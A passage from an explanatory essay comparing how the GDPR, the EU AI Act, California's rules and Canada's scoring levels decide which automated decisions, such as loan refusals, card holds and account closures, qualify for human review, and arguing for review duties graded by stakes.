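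Some entries could easily change with the person's circumstances. A mortgage applicant with two other offers can go elsewhere much more easily than the table assumes, and the €20 payment would matter more if it were for the last train home. Removing a catalogue would matter less to a musician who earns almost everything from concerts.

### Where the laws disagree about the eight

None of the methods covers the choice of the next song, and all treat home lending as serious, although California's exemption and the gap between the two EU credit directives weaken the protection in practice. The methods differ most on the cases in between.

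California excludes advertising from its rules. The AI Act lists targeted job adverts but not loan adverts. Under the GDPR's general test, the answer depends on the person. The 2018 guidelines say that most targeted adverts fall below the threshold, but they give the example of someone in financial difficulty who repeatedly sees adverts for high-interest loans and goes further into debt. A human reviewer could do little for that person, who needs the adverts to stop, or for someone who never saw a cheap loan advertised and so has nothing to appeal against.

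An auditor could find the second problem by comparing groups, though that may require data about ethnicity or religion. Under the law that postponed the AI Act's deadlines, companies may use such data to detect and correct bias even in systems outside the high-risk list, but only in exceptional cases where it is strictly necessary. The European Parliament and Council explained that those systems can also produce harmful biases.

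Lists can also fail to separate minor decisions from serious ones, as the card payment and the closed account show. California's list includes "transmitting or exchanging funds" with no minimum amount, so read literally it covers even a €20 hold, unless the exemption for bank data applies. The AI Act covers too little. Its entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and no other entry obviously covers a private bank's fraud software, so it treats a customer who loses an account to that software the same as one whose lunch payment is held for ten minutes. The general test easily separates the two cases, as would Canada's levels if a bank adopted them.

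EU laws differ on whether they cover the refused phone contract. The AI Act's list includes it because the entry is about assessing creditworthiness, whoever does it. The credit directive doesn't cover a phone service paid for monthly, because the customer isn't borrowing, but the refusal may count as a refusal of credit if the customer is buying the handset in instalments. The GDPR's test applied to CK's contract, which was for €10 a month, but another court might be less willing to apply it to such a small sum if no other company used the score.

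The musician's case may not fall under any of the lists. Removing a catalogue isn't lending or housing, and the entries on work were written for employees and contractors. The GDPR's general test seems to cover the loss of income, but it applies only to information about a person, so a band that trades through a company may have trouble relying on it. If the service hosts uploads, the right to complain under the Digital Services Act is more useful.

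### The price of a clear line and of a vague one

Lawmakers could replace descriptions and lists with a fixed threshold, granting human review to anyone who stood to lose at least €500. Companies and customers would know which cases qualified. But someone who stood to lose €490 would get no review, though hardly anybody thinks that €10 can turn a trivial loss into a serious one. Lowering the threshold to €400 would create the same problem for someone who stood to lose €390.

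The amount also leaves out how long the loss lasts and whether the person can absorb it. A list of decision types can miss differences in what is at stake too, since "lending" includes both a mortgage and a €50 purchase in instalments. And a list that lawmakers wrote in 2024 can't include a kind of decision that first appears in 2028.

A vague test avoids these mistakes, but the company applies it first, so it judges whether its own decision is significant. If it judges wrongly, the customer has to find out, complain and wait. The Uber drivers complained in 2020, and the fine that followed in 2026 is still under appeal. Vagueness can also lead cautious companies to provide safeguards for decisions that hardly affect anyone.

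Review on request softens both problems. A clear rule can cover a wide range of decisions cheaply if most people never use it, and the traveller who needs the last train can say so. On the earlier figures for contested refusals, each euro at stake is worth 8.5 cents of review:

0.25 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.085

The first product is the share of contested refusals that the reviewer rightly reverses, and the second is the share the reviewer wrongly reverses. A half-hour review that costs €40 is therefore worth its cost if the person stands to lose more than about €470. A five-minute check costs about €6.70, so the threshold falls to €79 if the check is just as accurate. If the hurried reviewer finds only half as many mistakes, the threshold is about €190.

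So a refused phone contract may not justify a half-hour review but could well justify a five-minute one. This is the argument for *graded duties*, which increase in steps with the stakes. A company might give reasons for every refusal, offer a short check of the facts for modest losses and a full review for larger ones, and have a person look at the case first when the loss would be severe and hard to reverse. If the company put a refused credit card one step too low, the applicant would still get a five-minute check instead of a half-hour review, whereas under a single cutoff the same mistake would leave them with no review at all.

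Graded duties have more boundaries to dispute, and Canada's scoring shows how an organisation can move across one. Regulators can reduce disputes by naming clear examples for each level, such as mortgages and account closures near the top, and applying the general test to everything else. They could also let customers request the next level up if they give a reason. Many such requests about one kind of decision would be good evidence that the company had put it on the wrong level.
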